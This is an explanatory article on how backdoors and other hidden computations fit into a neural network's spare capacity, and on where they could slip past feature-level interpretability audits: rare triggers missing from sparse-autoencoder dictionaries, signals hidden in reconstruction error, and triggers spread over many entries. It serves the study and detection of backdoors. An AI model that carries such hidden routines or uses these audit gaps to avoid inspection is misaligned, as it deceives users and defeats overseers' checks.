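# Detecting hidden computations in a neural network's spare capacity

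## What does it mean to hide a computation in a network's spare capacity?

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights rather than from code written line by line. The weights are millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network does some task well. A hidden computation is a routine in the network that its users do not know about and that ordinary use does not reveal. The best-studied kind is the backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign detector that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. The detector lost less than one per cent of its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

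Their detector did a second job without extra neurons, using room the network already had. That room is its spare capacity. Chip engineers face a similar problem, because a dishonest manufacturer can add a few gates to a circuit with millions of them. Engineers call the result a hardware trojan and have searched for such circuits for about twenty years.

### How features share neurons

Each neuron in a layer of a neural network outputs one number for a given input, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector. For a layer with a hundred neurons, this vector is a point in a hundred-dimensional space. The next layer multiplies the vector by its weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

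A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". On the usual account, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. This is a hypothesis about trained networks, but much of the work on inspecting them assumes it.

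If all directions had to be perpendicular, two neurons could hold two features and no more. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks exceed this limit when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. They let the directions overlap. This is superposition, and a case with three features in two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. (Red, green and blue will do as the features; *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also uses three colours in two dimensions.)

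We can place the three directions 120 degrees apart: red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, we multiply the activation vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, add the products and apply the ReLU. For any two of the directions, the products add up to −0.5, so each active feature lowers the reading of the other two by half its own strength, an error called interference.

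| True strengths (red, green, blue) | Activation vector | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one colour is present, the ReLU removes the interference and the network recovers the colour exactly. When two are present at full strength, it recovers each at half strength. A weak green beside a strong red disappears, and all three colours at full strength cancel out, giving the same output as an empty input.

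How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each of three colours is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, so adding the third feature causes almost no interference. If each is present half the time, they collide on half of all inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that rare features can be packed into superposition with little interference, while a frequent feature with the same overlap causes interference on many more examples. A backdoor relies on a feature that is almost never present in ordinary use, so it is among the easiest to pack in this way.

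That argument covers only the room needed to represent a feature. A hidden routine also has to compute with it. *Toy Models of Superposition* includes small circuits that compute absolute values with shared neurons, and it hypothesizes that real networks are noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones. But computing with features takes more room than representing them. The next section discusses how much more.

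### Spare capacity

Spare capacity is the extra computation a network could hold without performing noticeably worse on its ordinary task. How much a network has depends on which task counts as ordinary and how closely we measure performance.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) brought the idea into the backdoor literature in *Fine-Pruning*. They inferred that a network must have had spare learning capacity if it could learn to misbehave on some inputs while still doing well on the rest. Consistent with this, they could delete about two thirds to four fifths of the neurons in one late layer of each of three backdoored networks, for faces, speech and road signs, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to the original. Those networks were small by present standards, but large language models have idle neurons too. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) found neurons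 in current models whose removal barely changes the predictions, and fewer than ten of them were enough to hold a backdoor.

Spare capacity can also exist in neurons that are already in use. Liu and colleagues also built a backdoor that ran on the same neurons as the ordinary task. Superposition may explain why this can work, since a new direction can pass through neurons that already serve other purposes. An attacker might still prefer idle parameters for their durability. When many parties train one model jointly, a backdoor lasts longer in the parameters that training uses least, according to the taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025).

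### Stored data, buried networks and running routines

Two other kinds of hiding also use spare capacity, and one of them is storing data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes per billion parameters. A thief can use this capacity deliberately. *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (2026) describes an insider who smuggles patients' scans out of a medical platform inside the weights of a legitimate model, where the scans do nothing until someone extracts them.

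The other is to hide a whole second network. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) hid one inside an image classifier, where it stays inert until somebody extracts it with a secret key. Without the key, the network works only as an image classifier.

A hidden computation runs on the user's own copy of the model during the ordinary forward pass, the single sweep from input to output that happens whenever anyone uses the model, so nobody has to extract it first. Gu and colleagues point out that the simplest design for an attacker would be to add a separate small network that looks for the trigger and a final step that overrides the main network's answer. But the user usually specifies the architecture and would notice an added part, so the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the existing neurons by choosing only their weights.

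The same constraint gives an auditor something to look for. Stored scans can sit in the weights without ever affecting an answer, but a hidden routine has to test for its trigger and, when it fires, change the activations on the way to the output. The auditor might not recognise that change, however.

### Triggers and payloads

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden computation that changes a model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears in the input. The resulting behaviour is called the payload. For the road-sign detector, the trigger is the Post-it note and the payload is the wrong label. For a language model, the trigger might be a phrase, a date or the topic of a conversation, and the payload might be insecure code or a command that the model issues to a computer.

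Gu and colleagues set the attacker two conditions. The model must reach the accuracy that the user requires on test data the attacker has never seen, and its answer to any input with the trigger must differ from an honest model's. Researchers measure the second condition by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The ASR varied among the backdoors that Liu and colleagues reproduced. A face recogniser that identified anyone in a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person had an ASR of 100 per cent and was right on 97.8 per cent of clean pictures. A speech recogniser triggered by a burst of noise had an ASR of 77 per cent and was right on 99 per cent of clean recordings.

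Much of the evidence on finding backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Its organisers built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, and asked research teams to identify which models had them. From 2022 the teams also worked on removing the trojans. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) present the programme's final report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

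A trigger must be rare in normal use, or it would hurt the model's ordinary performance and raise suspicion, but it can be an everyday object. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An adversary has trained it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian, and the adversary decides who wears the patch.

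### Who could put one there

A supplier has the most freedom. Gu and colleagues consider one user who sends a network's design to an outside firm and gets trained weights back, and another who downloads a finished model and adapts it. Either user can measure accuracy on private test data. An auditor working for them has the weights and can run the model on any input, but has little or no information about how it was made. TrojAI treated this as the standard case. If the supplier sells only online access, the auditor also lacks the weights and sees only inputs and outputs. An employee who alters a model before its release can change the weights as freely as a supplier can, but the auditor is then the developer, who has the training records and perhaps an earlier copy.

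Someone who poisons training data controls far less, only a few examples in a collection that somebody else trains on. Reese and colleagues describe public image datasets whose pictures are spread over many web domains. Some of these domains expire and go up for sale, so a buyer could swap the pictures. Reese and colleagues also cite experiments in which poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of a language model's initial training data, and the effects lasted through later alignment training for three of four attack goals. The developer who audits such a model can inspect the data, the weights and the training run, which is as much access as anyone gets, but nobody can read a dataset the size of the web. A customer who later buys the model has no such access and must audit it like any other supplier's product.

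Training can also produce a trigger that nobody intended. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the network may come to rely on the grass to recognise cows. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Even an auditor with complete access may have no poisoned examples or tampered weights to look for. Calling the flaw "hidden" is a slight stretch because no one concealed it, but as with a planted trigger, the user has a network with a behaviour that ordinary tests do not reveal.

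As far as anyone knows, planted triggers still occur only in laboratory research. Reese and colleagues report that none were turning up in the wild, and that TrojAI's detection methods found no coordinated attack among models from public repositories. They rightly warn against taking comfort from this, since a detector that misses well-hidden backdoors would have given the same result.

### The hardware trojan

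Most chip companies design their chips and pay another firm, a foundry, to make them. The foundry can alter the circuit. A simple trojan needs two extra gates. The trigger is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and the attacker connects it to wires that seldom carry a 1. Suppose there are eight such wires, and each carries a 1 in one clock cycle out of a hundred, independently. All eight carry a 1 at once in one cycle out of 10 million billion, or about every four months on a chip that runs at a billion cycles per second. An attacker who knows which input sets all eight to 1 can fire the trigger at will.

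The payload is an XOR gate inserted into an important wire, with the trigger as its second input. The signal on the wire passes unchanged while the trigger is 0 and flips when the trigger is 1. Pan and Mishra, in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, give an example of this design with a three-gate trigger. Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, also describe a version with a counter, which activates the payload only after the trigger's rare condition has occurred many times.

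Chip engineers look for such circuits in three main ways. In logic testing, they feed the chip inputs that should activate its rarely active wires, then check the outputs for errors. In side-channel analysis, they measure power draw, temperature or delay for signs of extra gates. They also compare the suspect chip, for instance using electron-microscope images, with a golden reference, which is a chip or layout known to be clean.

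A backdoored network closely resembles a chip with a hardware Trojan. Pan and Mishra note that both have a rare trigger, a small payload, and normal behaviour until the attacker supplies the right input. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), one of the early papers on the subject, drew the same parallel and identified where it fails. A chip's design specifies which gates should be there, so any extra gate is wrong whatever it does. A trained network has no such specification for its weights. Its developer chose the architecture, the data and the training objective, but the training procedure found the weights, so no one can say what a given weight should have been. The buyer of a network therefore has, in the paper's phrase, no golden "chip" to compare it with.

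A wrong answer doesn't prove much either. A correct chip never gives one, but every network makes some mistakes, so a network that regularly confuses two kinds of road sign may be backdoored or just badly trained. Throughout the TrojAI programme, the teams' detectors kept flagging clean models for ordinary errors. The organisers reduced these errors by training the test models to as high an accuracy as they could, but an auditor who receives a model from outside can't control how well its maker trained it.

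## How much extra computation can a network hold?

A layer can store vastly more features than it has neurons, but it can compute far fewer new features than it can store. A backdoor must at least compute whether its trigger is present, so the limit on computation matters more to an attacker than the limit on storage.

### Storing features is cheap

In a layer of 4,096 neurons, at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/64 (one over the square root of the width). If we accept overlaps of up to 0.1, a standard probability bound guarantees room for at least 28,000 directions. Doubling the width to 8,192 squares that number, to about 780 million. This is why storage is said to grow exponentially with width. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) states the inverse relationship,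 that storing m features takes only on the order of log m neurons, as long as few of the features are active at once.

A network may store features too imprecisely to compute with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a case where a flat boundary separates "present" from "absent" for each of two features, but no further layer can make their AND separable in this way. The paper therefore sets a stricter standard, requiring every reading to be within a small error of the true value, 0 or 1.

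### Computing the AND of every pair

Hänni and colleagues studied a network that has to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. The naive design uses one neuron per pair, so a layer with 1,000 inputs needs 499,500 neurons. Each neuron adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Their alternative shares neurons. In a made-up example, 10,000 neurons each connect to a random 5 per cent of 1,000 inputs. Each neuron adds up its 50 or so inputs, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so it is active when at least two of them are on. Any given pair of inputs has about 25 neurons in common (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05), and we average those neurons to read the AND of the pair. If three inputs are on, the average readings are as follows.

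| State of the pair | Other inputs that are on | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| One on | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither on | 3 | 0 | 0.01 |

When both inputs in the pair are on, all 25 neurons output at least 1, and the few that also connect to the third active input output 2. When only one is on, it cancels the −1, so any other active input connected to a neuron activates it, but each of the two others connects to only 5 per cent of the neurons. When neither is on, a neuron becomes active only if it connects to two of the three other active inputs. A threshold at 0.5 almost always gives the right answer, though a few pairs share far fewer than 25 neurons by chance, so their readings are less reliable.

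This only works if few inputs are on. With 50 on, a pair with one member on would read about 2.5, which is more than the correct reading for a true AND. We could shrink the error by connecting each neuron to fewer inputs, but then we would need more neurons, or some pairs would share no neuron. In the design that Hänni and colleagues analyse, the error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the width.

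For very large networks, the width this design needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but real networks are far too small to benefit. Shi and colleagues point out that it is the eighth power, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, so the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as the naive design needs. The small example above does better because it allows an occasional wrong answer.

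Two extensions bring the design closer to what a backdoor would need. First, the inputs can themselves be in superposition, but they then interfere with each other, which raises the required width to roughly the square root of the number of inputs. Second, if each neuron subtracts 7 instead of 1, the same scheme computes ANDs of eight inputs, like the eight-wire trigger of a hardware trojan.

Longer routines need several layers, and errors in one layer feed into the next. Hänni and colleagues put a correction layer after each computing layer to push the readings back towards 0 and 1. They conclude that a network of width n can emulate a sparse circuit about n^1.5 gates wide, with twice as many layers as the circuit. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 262,000 gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe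 the argument as a proof sketch.

### Random networks contain these ANDs already

Hänni and colleagues also proved that the AND of every pair of input features can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights, before any training. An auditor who finds a readable AND therefore can't conclude that the network learned to compute it.

The reason is easiest to see if every weight is +1 or −1. To compute the AND of two inputs, we average the outputs of the neurons whose weights from those inputs have the same sign, then subtract the average for those whose weights have opposite signs. If both inputs are on, half of the same-sign neurons receive +2 and half receive −2, so their average after the ReLU is 1. The opposite-sign neurons receive 0, so the difference is 1. If only one input is on, half the neurons in each group receive +1 and half receive −1, so both groups average one half and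 the difference is 0. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons.

Suppose an auditor trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, and it detects "the user mentions a bank AND the date is after 2027", which looks like a trigger. A similar probe might have worked on a network that had learned nothing about such combinations. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) found that probes could read arbitrary XORs of concepts in language models (an XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). They give the same caution about features that automated tools extract. Because unused computations are common, an auditor who finds a computation still has to show that later layers use it, for instance by altering it and checking whether the output changes.

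The result probably helps attackers too. If a layer already contains a usable AND of the two conditions in a trigger, the attacker only has to connect it to a payload.

### An upper limit from counting

Adler and Shavit proved a limit on all such designs, with an argument that hardly depends on how the network works. The argument considers a single architecture that can output m ANDs in any order, where changing the order means changing only the weights. Ten ANDs have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the weights need at least that many different settings, which requires 22 bits. In general, m ANDs require on the order of m log m bits.

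A layer of n neurons that reads from another n neurons has n² weights. If each weight carries a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, the network holds on the order of n² bits. Specifying an arbitrary ordering of m features takes on the order of m log m bits, so computing the features in that ordering takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The bound holds even if the network gets a large minority of a suitable set of test inputs wrong, because the remaining correct answers still identify the ordering.

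For 4,096 neurons, n² is about 16.8 million weights. Dividing by the base-2 logarithm of 4,096, which is 12, gives a limit of about 1.4 million features, or roughly one for every 12 weights, ignoring constant factors.

Adler and Shavit also treat the case where the order of the outputs doesn't matter. When they allow errors as well, they can prove only that the weights need on the order of m bits, so the limit could be as high as n².

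Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of every pair of m inputs with only about √m neurons. That is far fewer than the bound allows for that many outputs, but it doesn't contradict the bound, because their network computes one fixed list of ANDs and its weights don't have to record a choice of outputs. An attacker who wants a particular routine does have to record it in the weights, so the counting argument is a better guide to that situation.

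Adler and Shavit also give a design that comes close to their limit. For ANDs whose inputs have few other uses, it assigns each AND its own random set of neurons and sends both inputs there. The neurons subtract 1 and apply the ReLU, and the network then averages over the set and cleans up the noise. The full design needs on the order of √m log m neurons, so 4,096 neurons are enough for 65,536 ANDs, again with constants dropped. It assumes at most two inputs are active. The required width roughly doubles with each additional active input, which rules the design out for anything like 50.

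### Interference with fifty active features

In practice a layer may have dozens of features active at once. If k features with random directions are active in a layer of n neurons, they disturb the reading of any other feature by about √(k/n). For 50 features and 4,096 neurons this is 0.11, against a true signal of 1. A threshold of 0.5 is about 4.5 times the typical disturbance, so if the noise follows a bell curve, about one reading in 330,000 is wrong. At that rate, a layer that stored 1.4 million features would misread about four of them on every input.

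An AND is harder to read than a single feature because it combines two noisy readings. Their sum is about 2 when both features are present and about 1 when only one is, and noise typically shifts it by 0.16. With a threshold of 1.5, the AND fires wrongly on about one in 1,500 inputs that contain just one of the two features. An attacker building a backdoor could raise the threshold to 1.7, which cuts these false alarms to about one in 300,000 but makes the backdoor miss its trigger about one time in 40. That would probably suit most attackers, since an attack success rate of 97 or 98 per cent is still high and a false alarm could expose them.

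*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the layer width needed to read every AND reliably when a single layer of threshold units reads from one stored vector. When only a tiny share of the m features are active, the required width is 16, 8, 4 or 2 times k log m, depending on two choices.

The width needed depends on whether success means that the average number of wrong answers goes to zero, or only that every answer is right on almost every input. The second standard takes less width because errors cluster. One badly disturbed feature spoils many of the ANDs that involve it, so a few very bad inputs can keep the average high. Raising the threshold above 1.5 helps because it gives more margin to pairs with one feature present, which greatly outnumber pairs with both.

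With 50 active features out of 1.4 million, the formulas of Li and colleagues give widths between about 9,400 and 14,500. The formulas describe very large networks, so these figures are rough, but all are well above 4,096. A layer of width 4,096 could not reliably read the AND of every pair of these features, though a backdoor needs only a few of those pairs.

### Packing whole circuits into a network

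A hidden routine might be more than a collection of ANDs. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea to small neural networks of any kind and asked how many would fit inside a large one if only a few were active at a time. They concluded that the number grows with the large network's number of weights rather than its number of neurons. Some of the mathematics was wrong, because the network's errors grew too fast from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes this with a layout that strictly limits how many neurons any two small circuits share, and the main conclusion still holds. If k circuits are active at once and each is w neurons wide, a network n neurons wide can hold about n²/(k²w²) of them.

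This formula gives about a million circuits for 4,096 neurons, with four neurons per circuit and one circuit active at a time. The corresponding formula for features that the network only stores gives about 10^55 features.

The gap comes from inactive circuits, which have no activations but still have weights. Signals from the active circuits leak into them, pass through their weights and return to the active circuits in the next layer as noise. Each inactive circuit adds only a little noise, but there are a great many of them. The noise starts in the second layer of computation, so it doesn't appear in experiments on one-layer networks.

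*Rotations in Superposition* describes a test of the theory on a network with hand-coded weights. The network was 1,000 neurons wide and contained 557 circuits of four neurons. If a circuit's switch was on, it rotated a two-dimensional vector a little further at every layer. The formula would allow 62,500 such circuits, but even 557 did not run reliably. With one circuit active, all 557 did better than a trivial guess for the first two rotations. With three active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. Once the noise was strong enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, and the errors compounded.

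In a discussion attached to that post, one of its authors says the theory works as long as the number of circuits times w²/n² stays below 0.004. At a width of 1,000, this allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without any sharing. Wider networks should fit more circuits than they could without sharing. If the same limit holds at 4,096 neurons, about 4,200 circuits would fit, containing some 16,800 small neurons in total, or about four times the number of real neurons.

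### A budget for a layer of 4,096 neurons

Suppose an attacker wants to hide a 1,000-gate routine in one such layer. The share of the layer's capacity it would take up depends heavily on which estimate we use.

| Basis of the estimate | Capacity of the layer | Share taken by 1,000 gates |
|---|---|---|
| Adler and Shavit's upper limit | 1.4 million | 0.07% |
| Hänni and colleagues' deep circuits | 262,000 | 0.4% |
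| Adler and Shavit's own design | 65,536 | 1.5% |
| *Rotations in Superposition*, scaled up | 16,800 | 6% |

The rows aren't quite comparable, because the last counts neurons in small circuits, while the others count AND gates and omit constants that could be large. But only the last row starts from a network that someone built and ran, and its figure is about 80 times lower than the first row's. Real capacity is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

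We can check the first row by calculating how much information the routine contains. Specifying each gate's two inputs from 1.4 million features takes about 40 bits, so 1,000 gates take 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated for memorised data, this would fill about 11,000 of the layer's 16.8 million weights, or 0.07 per cent. The agreement with the first row offers only limited reassurance, because both calculations count information and ignore noise.

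A simple backdoor would fit under any of these estimates because it needs only a handful of new gates. The hardware trojan in the earlier example had two gates, and a model already computes many features, such as a text's language or topic, that an attacker can combine into a trigger. The uncertainty matters for larger routines, such as one that has to follow a long conversation and plan a response. A larger routine could also be spread over many layers, which would reduce the share it takes up in each.

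### Does training find such circuits?

An attacker could in principle set the weights by hand, but most backdoors that researchers study come from training, so it matters whether training ever produces computation in superposition. People have argued about this using the results of one small experiment, which Shi and colleagues review.

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than it would have been if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and they took this as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

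Bhagat and colleagues (2026) disagreed, in *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*. The network had a path that carried its inputs around the neurons, through a random encoding whose directions overlapped slightly. They showed that this added a small linear mixture of the features to the target, alongside the ReLUs. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. Their curves come from single training runs, and they don't claim to have the full mechanism, but removing the mixture tests the original interpretation directly, and the result undermines it.

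The latest experiment suggests that training can find shared circuits if the loss favors them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used the task without the mixture. When they trained on squared error, the network again handled only half the features. When they raised the error to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, the network handled all 100 features imperfectly. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. They then copied one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, and the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network used the shared code, at least in this toy model.

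Two studies of networks trained on AND tasks support the same conclusion but describe different circuits. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found that small networks learned the routing in Adler and Shavit's design, with a separate set of neurons for each AND. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, describes dense circuits for the pairwise-AND task, unlike the sparse ones in the theoretical constructions. An auditor who searched only for the theoretical layout could miss a circuit that training had arranged differently.

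Large models may leave much of their theoretical capacity unused. One author of *Rotations in Superposition* reports early results in which models such as GPT-2 Small rarely had more independent circuit pieces than neurons in a layer, and doubts that any real model approaches one circuit per weight. It is less clear whether an attacker could use this spare capacity, given how quickly noise built up in the hand-coded network.

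### How much is already in use?

To estimate a network's spare capacity, we would subtract what it uses from what it could hold. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska et al., 2025) offers a way to measure what it uses. The method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. It calculates the Shannon entropy of the activity across these entries, which measures how evenly the activity is spread. The entropy is then converted into a number of "effective features", the number of neurons the layer would need to hold its features without interference. If this exceeds the actual number of neurons, the layer is using superposition.

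Four entries with equal shares of the activity count as four effective features. If one entry has 97 per cent and three have 1 per cent each, they count as about 1.2.

In toy models, where the true answer is known, the measure agreed closely with it. In networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, it gave about as many effective features as neurons. Bereska et al. also applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model, where its value varied from layer to layer much as other measures of complexity do.

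A feature count based on each feature's share of activity can miss backdoors. If a trigger feature never fires on the auditor's sample, it adds nothing to the count, so a model with a dormant backdoor could get the same score as a clean model.

The count also depends on how many features the SAE finds. Adler and Shavit cite a study that extracted about twelve million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers thought it quite likely that this was still orders of magnitude short of the full number. Even a complete list would count the features a model represents, while the limits above apply to the features it computes. As the random networks show, some of those computations may serve no purpose.

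The other number in the subtraction is no more certain, since estimates differ by a factor of 80 even for one layer of 4,096 neurons. Spare capacity also depends on how closely users check the model's ordinary performance, so nobody can yet state it for a large model, even to the nearest power of ten.

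## Where could a hidden computation slip past a feature-level audit?

An auditor who can't measure how much of a model's capacity is in use can instead break its activations into features and look for suspicious ones. This feature-level audit follows the three steps of reverse engineering described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025): taking a system apart, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses.

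### How the audit works

The auditor runs the model on a large body of text and records one layer's activation vector at every token (a word or piece of a word). The next step is to train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with a standard design. An encoder computes a strength fᵢ for each dictionary entry: it multiplies the activation vector x by learned weights, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. A decoder multiplies each strength by the entry's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average over tokens of

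|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum in brackets is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, the SAE could reproduce the activations without separating them into anything meaningful. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest entries for each token.

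The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token.

The auditor then labels the entries. Shu and colleagues describe two main methods. One is to collect the passages that activate an entry most strongly and look for what they have in common. The other is to calculate which output words the entry's direction makes more likely.

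Once the features are labeled, the auditor can search for suspicious labels. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking, and backdoors in code, but they warn against inferring much from the existence of these features, because a model can represent lying without lying. A clean model trained on text about backdoors will probably have a feature for them too.

The last step is to intervene on the entry, either by ablation, which sets its strength to zero, or by steering, which adds its direction to the activations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, ablation gives evidence about whether the entry is necessary for a behaviour on a given set of inputs, and steering gives evidence about whether it is sufficient in a given context.

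### Triggers that the training text lacks

An SAE learns only from the tokens it processes, so it may not learn a feature that rarely fires. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma Scope collection includes a dictionary of 524,288 entries trained on 8 billion tokens. A trigger feature that fires once in a billion tokens would fire about eight times during that training. If 60 entries are active on each token, the average entry fires about 900,000 times, so using an entry for almost any other feature would reduce the training loss far more.

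Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion entries, 1,900 times as many as in the example, to include one for a concept this rare. *The Geometric Wall* cites a scaling rule in which the amount of training text needed grows as the number of entries to the power 0.65. If we extend that rule from the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries, a billion entries would need about 5 trillion tokens. An SAE of that size for a layer of 4,096 neurons would have about 8 trillion weights. By comparison, all the dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* (2024) have a total of about 30 million entries, and training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

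Even if an entry for the trigger formed, the auditor might discard it as dead. Templeton and colleagues counted an entry as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. An entry that fires once in a billion tokens would look dead on 99 per cent of such samples. It would also be hard to notice among the other dead entries, which numbered about 22 million in their largest dictionary.

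Some dictionaries are trained on less text, including those in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which used one billion tokens. At that size, there is a 37 per cent chance that our trigger never appears. An attacker can also use a random string that no existing text contains as the trigger, and then adding more ordinary text will not help.

This gap is well established for harmless knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60 per cent of them. A concept without its own entry may still be detectable through other entries. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes an SAE trained on pictures that excluded one class, a fish called the tench. Combinations of entries for other things could still partly identify the tench. A new trigger would probably activate some existing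 entries too, but their labels would be unrelated to it, and the auditor would see these activations only by running the model on the trigger.

### What the dictionary fails to reproduce

Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent in the reconstruction error. A trigger signal could be much smaller than this error. If 50 features of equal strength are active, as in the earlier example, one more adds about 2 per cent to the squared length of the activation vector.

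The part of a model's activations that a feature dictionary fails to reconstruct matters to the model's behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 that replaced one layer's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training compute.

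Bigger dictionaries may not solve this. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the reconstruction error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error, and this half probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. When the dictionaries grew but the number of active entries per token stayed fixed, the other half stayed about the same size in the middle layers. That half also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

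Engels and colleagues' results show that the error has room for a backdoor and can affect the output. They did not plant one, so the results don't show that a backdoor would end up there. To rule out a backdoor in the error, an auditor would need a limit on how much the error can change the output. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) call for such guarantees in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, which is a research agenda rather than a finished method.

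The auditor can at least examine the error as well as the entries. Engels and colleagues could predict 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's size from the activations. A token with a much larger error than predicted might deserve a closer look.

### Signals spread over many entries

The dictionary can also represent a signal without any single entry standing out. Suppose a trigger's direction is a mixture of 25 perpendicular entries, each active at strength 0.2. The squares of these strengths add up to 1, so the combined signal is at full strength even though each entry is only weakly active.

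Labels based on the strongest examples would not help here. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that they give a false sense of security. For instance, most of the text that activates the entry labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" has nothing to do with the bridge. The post also suggests that weak activity in several entries could combine to make a model deceptive. This is only an argument, and the post mentions evidence against it. When Anthropic's researchers ablated a single entry for errors in code, the model predicted the output of faulty code as if the fault were absent, so that one entry seems to account for most of the behaviour.

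There is better evidence that ordinary concepts get split up, and the sparsity penalty is one reason. In the earlier colour example, red at (1, 0) plus green at (−0.5, 0.87) gives (0.5, 0.87), also of length 1. Representing the two colours with their own entries adds 2λ to the penalty. An extra entry for "red and green together" adds only λ and leaves no error. If the SAE learns that entry, "red" stops firing on inputs that are both red and green. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists feature absorption, in which a general entry fails to fire because a more specific one has absorbed its direction, among the standard measures of an SAE's quality.

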